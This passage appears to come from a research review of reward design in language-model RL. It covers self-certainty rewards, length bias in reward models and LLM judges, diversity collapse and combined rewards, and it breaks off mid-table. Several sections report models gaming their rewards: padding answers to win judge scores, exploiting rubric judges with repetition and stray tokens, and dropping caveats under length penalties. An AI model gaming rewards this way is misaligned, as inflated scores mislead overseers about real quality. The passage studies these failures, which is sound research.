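In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the reward instead. They first reproduced the decline with Intuitor. Between updates 30 and 80, the self-certainty of Qwen3-1.7B rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while its accuracy on MATH problems fell from 73.4% to zero. Answers also became more repetitive. The most frequent word made up 9.1% of the average answer at the model's best point and 11.5% at the end. In one example, the model repeatedly listed and rechecked the divisors of 284 but left out 142, which it had calculated earlier.

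The method sorts each answer's tokens from most to least certain, divides them into ten groups, and averages the certainty in each group. One answer beats another if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten groups, so a few extremely predictable stretches can't make up for uncertainty elsewhere. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three-quarters of the other answers to the same prompt, and 0 otherwise. The method also excludes answers below a minimum length (550 tokens in the reported comparison) from the update, so that training doesn't reinforce stopping early.

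In that comparison, accuracy fell from a peak of 69.7% to 62.7% with Intuitor, from 69.2% to 65.2% with the minimum length alone, and from 73.4% to 72.7% with the full method. The length rule therefore explains only part of the improvement. In a separate test, simply giving a reward of 1 to the two most certain answers in each group failed, with accuracy falling from a peak of 75.9% to 6.1%.

The full method also beat GRPO trained with correct answers on both Qwen models, averaging 39.2% against 36.1% on one and 45.3% against 43.8% on the other, but it scored lower on Llama, 26.2% against 27.6%. Lu and colleagues present these results as support for the method. The Qwen results are surprising because the method's reward has no access to the correct answers. The correct-answer runs may have been poorly tuned, or the minimum length may have encouraged fuller reasoning. The new reward still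 measures only confidence, so an answer that is wrong but confident throughout can win every comparison.

### Repetition after preference tuning in speech

Repetition can also appear when training does not reward likelihood. In *Slamming*, Maimon, Elmakies and Adi (2025) trained a small speech model, which predicts short units of sound instead of text, for 24 hours on a single graphics processor. They spent the last half hour on DPO, using 47,000 pairs of spoken sentence continuations in which only one of each pair made sense. In early tests, the tuned model assigned higher likelihoods but repeated itself, which the researchers describe as a known problem with DPO.

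Maimon and colleagues had already removed examples with obvious repetition, so the model probably did not learn to repeat itself from its training pairs. One possible cause is that DPO tends to move probability to answers outside the pair, which could include repetitive ones. A repetition penalty, which makes sounds less likely once they have occurred, reduced the problem. The team did not measure how often the model repeated itself before they added the penalty, so the size of the effect is unknown.

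Predictable text can also distort the evaluation of such models. The researchers transcribed the generated speech and measured its perplexity under a text model. DPO improved the perplexity from 88.3 to 62.8. A recording that loops would also get a low perplexity, so they compared models only at similar levels of repetition.

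## Whether reward models and LLM judges improve answers or only lengthen them

Training on scores from a reward model or an LLM judge usually raises results on open-ended benchmarks. Some researchers take this as evidence that the answers become more useful. Others point out that LLM judges also grade the benchmarks and tend to favor the same long, neatly formatted answers as the training reward. A model's answers can become more useful and also benefit from this preference, so researchers need to know how much of the gain remains after correcting for length and whether human readers notice it.

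### Where the preference for length comes from

Length bias begins in the preference data. People often choose the longer of two answers, sometimes rightly, because it contains more information. A reward model trained on these choices can use length as a proxy for quality, since length is easier to detect than accuracy or clarity.

Optimization magnifies even a weak preference for longer answers. Suppose raters choose the longer of two otherwise similar answers 55% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry formula, this corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal model multiplies the odds of the longer answer by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. A model that wrote both versions equally often before optimization would write the longer one 88% of the time afterward.

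Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much answer length mattered in early open models. They trained Llama-7B models with PPO against reward models for three tasks: WebGPT (general questions, with human preferences), Stack (technical questions, with upvotes as preferences) and RLCD (conversations, with machine-made preferences). They then repeated the training with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. Win rates are against the starting model, as judged by language models.

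| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, before → after | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The researchers calculated the second row by sorting answers into groups of similar length and measuring how much the reward had risen within each group. The 2% figure for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the figure was 15%.

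A reward based only on length matched the reward model on all three tasks. However, the judges did not simply choose the longer text. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the model before this training gave an average of 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out padding and so pushed the model toward more descriptive answers.

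These reward models were weak by current standards. The WebGPT reward model picked the preferred answer in 61.5% of test pairs, and its scores correlated with length at 0.72. Balancing the training pairs by length removed the correlation but lowered accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so the model had evidently learned little apart from length. On RLCD, balancing hardly reduced the correlation, so it is not a reliable fix.

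### Correcting the scores

The statistical model behind AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate is a logistic regression. In simplified form,

chance of winning = σ( q + b · tanh(Δ/s) + d )

where q is the system's advantage over its opponent, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the typical size of such differences, b is the fitted effect of length, and d adjusts for the prompt. The tanh function levels off, so an enormous difference in length counts for little more than a large one. Setting Δ to zero removes the effect of length. If q is 0.2, length adds 0.65 and d is zero, the raw win rate is 70% and the controlled one is 55%.

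According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), this correction raised AlpacaEval's agreement with LMSYS Arena, a ranking based on votes by human users, from 0.94 to 0.98. Style control adds similar terms for headings, lists and bold text. In the experiments by Yin and colleagues, the advantage of training on chat with a reward model barely changed after such an adjustment.

The regression cannot separate padding from useful detail. If a system's longer answers win because they contain more information, the correction may attribute part of that benefit to length. The correction also changes only the reported score, so the model remains as verbose as before.

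Developers can instead correct the reward by estimating how scores rise with length and subtracting that trend. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* cites a study in which this raised the average score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points on RewardBench, which tests whether they pick the better of two answers. Some correlation between length and reward is legitimate, since longer answers can be better, but corrections do not always have the intended effect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found correlations of about 0.27 to 0.37 in models that developers had trained to have no length bias, and its own correction increased the highest of these to 0.44.

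### A case where the judge and human readers disagreed

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on about 29,500 open-ended prompts with four different rewards:

- ROUGE-L measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the same order.
- BERTScore compares the meaning of the two texts through a language model's internal representations.
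- GRM-Llama-3B is a general reward model that sees no reference answer.
- PrefBERT, the researchers' own reward model, has only 150 million parameters and compares an answer with the reference. They trained it on 19,000 answers with quality ratings from 1 to 5.

GPT-4 scored the trained models' answers from 1 to 5, and human raters scored the answers to a sample of 150 prompts using the same scale and criteria. The markdown column shows how many answers used structured formatting, and the repetition column shows the percentage of adjacent word pairs that were repeats.

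| Training | GPT-4 score | Human score | Words | Markdown | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 | 28.9% | 4.7% |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 | 21.9% | 8.6% |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 | 24.0% | 4.6% |
| General reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 | 66.8% | 4.2% |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 | 81.3% | 4.3% |
| Supervised, on reference answers | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 | 16.0% | 8.3% |

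GPT-4 gave the model trained with the general reward model the highest score of the six, while the human raters placed it below the untrained model. By step 60 of training, this model was writing up to the limit of 1,024 tokens. Its average of 710 words is roughly 950 tokens, so if the same limit applied in testing, it probably cut many answers short. This would fit the raters' complaints that the answers were wordy and incomplete. They may therefore have marked the model down for missing endings as well as excess length.

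The long answers repeated word pairs slightly less often than the untrained model's answers did, so repetition did not cause the problem. Formatting did not cause it either, since the PrefBERT model used markdown even more often and raters commented that formatted answers were easier to read. A style correction would have removed some of the credit for formatting, which these raters liked.

PrefBERT may have avoided the growth in length because it compares each answer with a reference, and the answers in these datasets average 185 words. A scorer without a reference lacks this guide to length. The two rewards based on textual similarity did little to improve this model and seriously harmed a smaller one with 1.5 billion parameters, whose GPT-4 score fell from 3.21 to 2.62 with ROUGE-L and to 2.47 with BERTScore.

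The human evidence has weaknesses. The four raters were authors of the study, and although they did not see the models' names, answers of 710 words are easy to recognize. When they also ranked the answers to each prompt, the model trained with the general reward model came below the untrained model on each of the three datasets but above it in the combined figure. PrefBERT's overall score of 3.36 is lower than its score on any of the three datasets (3.5 to 3.6), so at least one of these numbers is wrong. Such errors can't easily explain a gap as large as that between 3.99 and 2.55, but small differences between the other models mean little.

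### Checking a judge against experts

Researchers can also test a reward directly by comparing its scores with expert opinion, as Liu and Liu (2025) did in *Enhancing Speech Large Language Models through Reinforced Behavior Alignment* for a model that answers spoken requests. Their method, VIRBA, combines a judge's score with a verifier for checkable answers, a reward for reasoning only as much as a question needs, and an invariance reward. The invariance reward is higher when the model gives equivalent answers to the same request in different voices, accents and levels of noise.

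| Reward | Correlation with experts | Agreement on the better answer | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge only | 0.56 | 68.4% | 0.31 |
| Judge with length control | 0.61 | 71.5% | 0.12 |
| Judge and verifier | 0.66 | 75.2% | 0.14 |
| Judge and invariance | 0.64 | 73.0% | 0.13 |
| Full VIRBA reward | 0.71 | 78.6% | 0.08 |

The judge alone disagreed with the experts on almost a third of comparisons. Controlling for length improved agreement by about three points, so length explains only a small part of the judge's errors. Adding a verifier reduced length bias almost as much as controlling for length, presumably because the verifier rewards correct answers regardless of length. But the test set included questions with checkable answers, so the verifier may help less with purely open-ended requests.

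All these figures come from a fixed collection of answers. The answers that a reward overrates may be rare in such a collection, so a reward can pass this kind of check and still train a model to produce overrated answers.

### What a length penalty can disturb

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that removing one bias can shift the pressure of training to another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on general requests, using a Skywork reward model and a length penalty:

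reward = reward model's score − λ · (number of tokens)/100

They used three values of λ and repeated each run with four random seeds. Afterward, they asked the models factual questions from TriviaQA and had them state how likely each answer was to be right. The last row of the table gives the chance that a model stated more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one.

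| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| MMLU accuracy (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

With the stronger penalty, the models wrote shorter answers to ordinary requests but became less accurate and more confident on factual questions. Training without a penalty had neither effect, so the penalty caused the drop in accuracy and the rise in confidence. Lamparth and colleagues explain that expressions of doubt make answers longer and that reward models tend to score confident text highly. Under a length penalty, dropping caveats therefore tends to raise the reward in two ways.

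That mechanism is plausible but unproven. The researchers did not test whether confidence contributed more to the reward after they added the penalty, and stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15. Results also varied widely between seeds, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52% for accuracy at λ = 8. Without a penalty, answers had grown by only 6%, perhaps because training limited them to 256 tokens, so there was little excess length to remove. The weaker penalty returned answers to about their original length and did much less damage. The clearest harm appeared when the penalty made answers 11% shorter than before training, which suggests that overcorrection was at least part of the problem. The researchers did not measure the quality of open-ended answers in these runs, so the penalty may have improved those answers.

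A length penalty could also affect sycophancy. The researchers examined 14,375 responses by eight models to people who had asked an online forum whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged all of these people to be at fault. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, so a length penalty might favor them. In the training runs, however, the models did not become significantly more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected.

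Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published corrections by using the corrected reward models to select the best of several answers. The first correction fits a curve to reward and length across all prompts and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, it lowered the average overall correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But selection compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those, the four newer reward models tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction. In three of them, this length bias was stronger than the original one, whichever direction that had taken. The length-controlled win rate fell with two reward models and rose with two others.

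The first correction failed within prompts because it fitted one curve to all the answers together, which mixed two sources of variation in length. An essay request gets a longer answer than a simple factual question, and two answers to the same request can also differ in length. The second correction removes a direction in the reward model's internal representation that separates long and short answers to the same prompt. It brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five reward models and improved the selected answers with four of them. Corrections can therefore work if they target the comparisons that training will make.

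The paper also proves that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or removes something useful. The outcome depends on which answers the starting model tends to write, so the same reward can give different outcomes with two starting models. The researchers surveyed 30 earlier studies of bias correction, and none reported enough about the trained models to rule out a shift to another bias.

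### Rubrics, repetition and stray symbols

A model can also learn to exploit a judge that follows a rubric. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories. In the baseline, a judge used a fixed rubric to give each story a single score from 0 to 1. The scores rose almost to the maximum, but the trained model's win rate against the untrained model, as judged by GPT-5.2, leveled off at around 55% to 65%.

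In the researchers' own method, a frozen copy of the starting model compares stories in pairs, one criterion at a time. A story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins against seven others written for the same prompt. Training begins with a single criterion and adds another every 100 steps, up to 13. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest. The researchers chose the 100-step interval because, in runs that used one criterion throughout, stories kept improving on that criterion but their overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined.

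The table compares the two trained models with the original. The repetition score measures how often short sequences of words recur. The last two columns give win rates against the original on two sets of writing prompts, and the final column shows the range of win rates with GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and DeepSeek V3.2 as judges.

| Model | Repetition score | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
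| Original | 11.51 | | |
| Fixed rubric | 13.58 | 57.5% | 51.7–61.1% |
| Rubric curriculum | 7.52 | 73.9% | 59.2–69.3% |

Training on the fixed rubric made the stories more repetitive than before training, while training on the curriculum made them less repetitive. Some stories from the fixed-rubric model also contained stray tokens, such as a string of underscores and symbols where an opening sentence should have given the length of a reporter's career. A human reader would notice this immediately, but the judge evidently did not penalize it enough to prevent it.

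Most of the advantage on FictionBench came from comparing stories instead of scoring them separately. Pairwise comparison with the full rubric from the start reached 69.6%, while the curriculum with separate scores reached 55.7%. Average scores under pairwise comparison stay at one half, so a model cannot approach the maximum by learning to satisfy the judge on every story. For medical answers on HealthBench, however, the curriculum with separate scores did nearly as well as the full method. The researchers suggest that medical criteria, such as whether an answer lists side effects, are easier to score without a comparison.

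Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from the original model and one from the model trained with the full method, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. The trained model's longer stories did not win significantly more often than its shorter ones, so length is unlikely to explain the preference. The evidence that the curriculum works better than the fixed rubric comes from LLM judges and the repetition scores, because the annotators did not compare the two.

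### How much of the gain survives

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, provide the most direct test of whether a modern reward model can raise benchmark scores without longer answers. They trained Qwen3 models on chat prompts with a Skywork reward model, whose scores they converted to a scale from 0 to 1. In some runs they multiplied each reward by

1 / (1 + α · length / average length in the group)

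With α at 0.33, this factor is 0.75 for an answer of average length, 0.60 for an answer twice as long, and 0.86 for one that is half as long. Because the factor multiplies the reward, a bad answer gains almost nothing from being short. Subtracting a length penalty instead gives a short answer an advantage however bad it is. Every subtractive penalty the researchers tried quickly shortened the answers and lowered the underlying reward.

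| Model and training | Arena-Hard | Tokens | AlpacaEval | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Reward model | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Reward model with length factor | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Reward model | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Reward model with length factor | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

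The 8B model gained more with the length factor than without it, and its answers stayed almost exactly as long as before. On AlpacaEval, the 4B model's score fell when its answers nearly tripled in length but rose when they grew only slightly. A model can therefore make a large gain on these benchmarks without writing longer answers. In the early WebGPT experiment, by contrast, almost all the improvement in reward came with longer answers. But LLM judges also produced these benchmark scores, and the judges would probably miss a loss of factual accuracy like the one Lamparth and colleagues found.

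Human ratings show a smaller and less consistent gain than GPT-4's scores do. In the study by Li, Chang and colleagues, GPT-4 gave a score of at least 4 to 53% of the untrained model's answers, 71% of the PrefBERT model's and 72% of those from the model trained with the general reward model. Human raters gave such scores to 38%, 51% and 32%. With PrefBERT, the human figure rose 13 points and GPT-4's rose 18, but with the general reward model the human figure fell 6 points. The PrefBERT result and the annotators' preference for the curriculum-trained stories suggest that these rewards can produce improvements that people recognize. But a high score from an LLM judge is not good evidence of such an improvement when training more than triples the length of the answers.

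## How the type of reward affects the variety of answers

Tuned models usually give less varied answers than their base models. Some of this loss is intended, because training is meant to remove wrong answers. But a model can also lose variety among its correct answers, for example by always using algebra on problems it sometimes solved with a diagram. It can even stop solving some problems that it used to solve once in a hundred attempts. Overall variety can fall in all three cases, so a fall alone does not show that training did harm.

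### Variety in the Olmo 3 models

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters: the base model, six RL-Zero models and six checkpoints from the full Think and Instruct pipelines. Both pipelines apply supervised training, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Think models reason at length before answering, while Instruct models answer directly.

Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, which included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. The main measure was semantic diversity, the average distance between the embeddings of each pair of answers. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an answer's meaning, produced here by a separate language model. Semantic diversity is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing. The researchers also measured the variety of word sequences, how often answers contradicted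 each other, and the effective number of different answers. For the Think models, they compared only the final answers, without the reasoning.

The table shows how much semantic diversity changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Models | Supervised training | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
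| RL-Zero, average | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss came before reinforcement learning. Think's supervised examples came from only two teacher models, which probably explains the steep fall. Instruct's supervised training began from the Think checkpoint that had already lost 62%, so its figure of −38 is a partial recovery. The researchers attribute this recovery to Instruct's wider range of sources.

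Varied wording can hide a loss of semantic diversity. In the Think model's stories, the word variety score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Making the Think models answer without reasoning did not restore diversity, so the narrowing does not come from the reasoning format.

### Lost errors and lost alternatives

On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues remeasured diversity among only the correct answers. They report that 83% of the loss of diversity remained on IFEval, 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on the MBPP programming problems and less than 10% on HumanEval. So on HumanEval, most of the diversity that training removed was among incorrect programs.

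These shares are rough. On MBPP, the Think model's published averages fall by 0.202 among all answers and 0.132 among correct ones, which implies a share of 65% instead of 38%. Each model's average also covers only the problems that model solved at least twice, and for the base model those are mostly easier ones.

Variety among correct answers is useful in majority voting, where a program samples many answers and returns the most common one. The RL-Zero mathematics model and the Think model without its reasoning both solved about 49% of algebra problems on the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

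Both final models solved more of the algebra problems at least once in 16 attempts than the base model did, although both had lost more than half of its diversity on this task. The base model solved 75.6% of the problems, the final Think model 78.8%, and the final Instruct model 81.2%.

### Comparing the rewards used in RL-Zero

Among the RL-Zero models, the one trained on instruction following kept 99% of the base model's semantic diversity and the first one trained on code kept 88%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that more specific rewards reduce diversity more, with format checks reducing it least, unit tests most, and mathematics in between.

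The data support this ranking only weakly. The instruction-following model's 99% depends on CRUXEval, a task about predicting what a program does, where its diversity doubled from 0.239 to 0.491. Without that task, it kept about 93% of its diversity. On the eight tasks outside reasoning and code, a second code model, which trained for longer, kept about 94%, slightly more than the instruction-following model's 92%. The ranking also omits the general-chat model, whose reward came from an LLM judge. That model kept about 87%, apparently less than either code model.

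Each reward also came with its own prompts, so comparing the RL-Zero models with each other doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reward. Comparing them with the full pipelines isolates it even less, because the pipelines add supervised training on more than two million examples. The RL-Zero models may have kept their variety partly because they changed less. Think and Instruct answered 93% and 80% of GSM8K problems correctly at the first attempt, far more than any RL-Zero model. Their stories beat the base model's about 97% of the time, compared with about half the time for RL-Zero.

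Both pipelines ended with the same kind of reinforcement learning, but it slightly increased the variety of answers in Think and reduced it in Instruct. A reward's effect on variety evidently depends on how much variety the model has left.

### Hundreds of attempts at the same problem

Sixteen attempts may be too few to reveal which problems a model can no longer solve after tuning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) allowed hundreds. They compared open models before and after training with verifiers, on mathematics, programming and problems that involve images. The tuned models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more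 of the problems than its tuned version within 128 attempts.

Lucky guesses could produce this pattern, so Yue and colleagues took 25 GSM8K questions that each model rarely solved and read the reasoning behind its correct answers. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 questions, and the tuned model to 23 of its 25. Programming results showed the same reversal, and a program is very unlikely to pass every unit test by luck.

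They also followed one model through training. Its accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while its pass@256 steadily fell. Several changes failed to remove the reversal:

- Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results.
- Sampling 32 answers per prompt instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still won at large k.
- A weak KL penalty left accuracy about the same and made pass@128 much worse.
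- Sampling the tuned model more randomly, until its entropy matched the base model's, recovered only part of the loss.

A model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, beat its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that such distillation can add new ways of reasoning, whereas current training with verifiers only makes existing ones more frequent.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the reversal. The base model solved nearly all of the problems that the tuned model solved. To show that the base model could have written the tuned model's solutions, the researchers measured how predictable they were to the base model, but only for two problems.

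### Whether training makes new problems solvable

Supporters of prolonged reinforcement learning reply that training stopped too early, and that the tuned model eventually pulls ahead if training continues. The paper introducing the ProRL method makes this argument.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply almost the opposite way, that developers train too long on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate

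k · (1 − p)^(k−1)

For k = 256, the rate at which pass@k rises with p, the chance that a single sample is correct, is 256 when p is zero and practically zero when p is one in eight. Further improvement on a problem that the model already solves in one of its eight training samples therefore adds almost nothing to pass@256. Training still concentrates probability on the solutions the model samples most, and the side effects can leave the model unable to solve other problems.

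They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems for 20 passes. Between passes 5 and 20, average accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight samples had failed, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. GRPO would learn nothing from these problems because it subtracts the group's average reward, which leaves zero when all eight rewards are equal. A reward of −1 for each wrong answer, without that subtraction, still pushes the model toward other answers.

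Chen and colleagues also found that, after ordinary training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but failed a larger number that the base model had solved. Chance accounts for some of these changes. A model that solves a problem in 0.2% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so it may seem to gain or lose the ability to solve that problem when its success rate hasn't changed. The rise in overall pass@256 after training on failures is better evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves. Because the long run repeated the same problems, its decline is weak evidence about the effects of prolonged training on new and varied ones.

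Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, claims to settle the dispute with a theorem. In his model, a language model has a fixed set of strategies that it uses on all problems, and training changes only how often it uses each one. Suppose strategy A solves nine problems out of ten and strategy B solves only the tenth. A model that uses A 70% of the time and B 30% has an average accuracy of 66%, and given 64 attempts at each problem, it almost certainly solves all ten. If training makes it always use A, its average accuracy rises to 90%, but it can never solve the tenth problem.

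Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problem, any gain in average accuracy must lower the success rate on at least one problem. If, in addition, only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest problems, the base model is certain to outperform the fine-tuned model when both get many attempts per problem (large k). A gain in average accuracy need not lower the success rate on any problem when one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem.

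The theorem explains how a reversal can arise, but it does not prove that reinforcement learning never adds abilities, because it assumes that training neither improves existing strategies nor creates new ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly treats ordinary training as reweighting what the base model already writes, and suggests distillation and search as sources of new solutions. In Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, however, training seemed to extend a skill to longer problems.

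Both sides now accept that standard training with a verifier often reduces the range of problems a model can solve in hundreds of attempts, but they still disagree about whether this is a limit of reinforcement learning or a fault of current recipes. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and smaller comparisons, such as the pass@32 results of Yin and colleagues, are too noisy to settle the question.

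### How equally good answers can collapse into one

Correct alternatives disappear even though a verifier gives every correct answer the same reward. This happens partly because the KL-regularised optimum keeps equally rewarded answers in the same proportions as in the reference model, however weak the KL penalty. Suppose the reference model writes one correct answer 30% of the time, another 2% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. If training removes the wrong answers, the optimal model gives the two correct answers about 94% and 6% of the time. The rarer answer has become more common, but the model now gives the other one almost every time. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, stress that better exploration would not help, because this lopsided distribution is the optimum of the objective.

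Unequal rewards can reduce variety much more. If β is 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a difference of 0.1 in reward multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 10⁴³. In theory, a reward model should therefore reduce variety more than a pass-or-fail check, because it rarely gives two good answers identical scores. The low diversity of the general-chat RL-Zero model fits this prediction, but its different prompts could also explain it.

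Real training can also favor one of two equally rewarded answers. In a simplified model with one adjustable score per answer, basic policy-gradient training without a KL penalty changes the balance between two correct answers at the rate

change in log(p_a/p_b) = (p_a − p_b) · (1 − accuracy)

Although both answers earn the full reward, training favors the more common one because the model samples it more often, so it is reinforced more often. In the example above, by the time accuracy reaches 99%, the common answer has a probability of 98.5% and the rare one has fallen from 2% to 0.5%.

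*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) notes that without a penalty, nothing in the objective preserves diversity. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a KL penalty opposes the pressure to collapse without removing it, and needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability, which gives rare successes more weight.

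GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the rewards of good answers so that the optimum makes them equally likely. They take the good answer z that the reference model finds most probable and give every other good answer y a reward of

r(z) + β · log[π₀(z)/π₀(y)]

With β at 0.1, the rare answer in the example would receive a reward of 1.27 instead of 1, just enough to cancel its 15-to-1 disadvantage. The researchers report that this method improved quality and diversity in language models and in models that generate molecules. A scorer that wrongly accepts strange answers would be a problem for this method, because the least probable answers receive the largest rewards.

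### Rewarding varied stories

Developers can also reward variety itself. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to write stories that differ in genre, tone, style and names. They first trained the base models on 18 million tokens of fiction, then restored most of the ability to follow instructions by adding 60% of the difference between the original instruction-tuned and base weights.

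The next training stage used GRPO, with ten stories per prompt. An LLM judge checked whether each story followed the prompt, reached an ending and avoided comments about itself. Only stories that passed at least two of the three checks could earn the diversity reward, so the model could not earn it by writing varied nonsense.

The diversity reward depends on the other stories in the group. For genre, tone and style, it is highest when the ten stories are spread evenly over the available categories. For names, a story with only one name gets a reward of 1 if no other story uses that name, and 0.28 if the name appears in three of the ten stories.

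The researchers also trained a version of the Llama model using the distance between story embeddings as the diversity reward. The table compares the two rewards. Coverage is the share of the nine genres, three tones or three styles that appear among ten stories, and quality is the average of four checks by the judge.

| Llama model | Quality | Genre coverage | Tone coverage | Style coverage | Embedding distance |
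|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction-tuned | 0.922 | 0.210 | 0.603 | 0.542 | 0.125 |
| After training on fiction | 0.742 | 0.270 | 0.717 | 0.684 | 0.174 |
| Then embedding-distance reward | 0.959 | 0.319 | 0.616 | 0.539 | 0.230 |
| Then story-trait reward | 0.990 | 0.382 | 0.832 | 0.801 | 0.226 |

With either reward, the model's stories differed from one another in meaning by about the same amount, but only the story-trait reward increased the range of tones and styles. The embedding reward reduced both ranges below their level after training on fiction. Both runs started from the same model, so this is unusually direct evidence that the choice of reward determines which kind of variety improves.

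The starting model also affected diversity. When the researchers applied the story-trait reward to the original instruction-tuned model, without first training it on fiction, its average diversity score rose only from 0.378 to 0.447, compared with 0.705 for the full method.

The same kind of judge supplied the training reward and the coverage scores, so the human ratings are an important check. Three people rated sets of five stories for 30 prompts on a 1-to-5 scale. They gave the full method 4.02 for quality and 3.87 for diversity. DQO, an earlier method that also optimizes both, scored 4.01 and 2.82. Another, DDPO, scored 1.79 and 2.95, although its stories were slightly further apart in embedding distance than the full method's. The raters did not compare the full method with the original model. Human-written stories for the same prompts had an average embedding distance of 0.297, so the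 trained model's stories were still more alike than those of different human writers.

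## What happens when rewards are combined

A constraint check doesn't measure the quality of an answer, and a reward model often fails to detect when an answer breaks the constraint. Developers therefore combine several rewards, hoping to keep the gains from each while using one to prevent the damage another would cause.

Developers combine rewards in four main ways. They can take a weighted sum of the scores for each answer, or use a gate, which counts the second score only if the answer passes a check. They can also give each kind of prompt its own reward, such as unit tests for programming and a reward model for conversation. Or they can train in stages, with a different reward in each.

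### How one score can dominate a sum

When rewards are summed, their weights do not fully determine how much each one influences training. Only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt affect the update, so a reward with widely spread scores can dominate one with a narrow range, even if both have a weight of 1.

In the invented example below, a check returns 0 or 1 and a reward model's scores range from 2 to 8. The last three columns give each answer's advantage when training adds the raw scores, when it first rescales each reward to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and when it uses a gate. The gate follows a formula that *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used for instruction following, in which a failing answer earns 0 and a passing answer earns 1 + σ(rescaled reward-model score).

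| Answer | Check | Reward model | Raw sum | Rescaled, then added | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1.39 | −0.34 | +0.86 |
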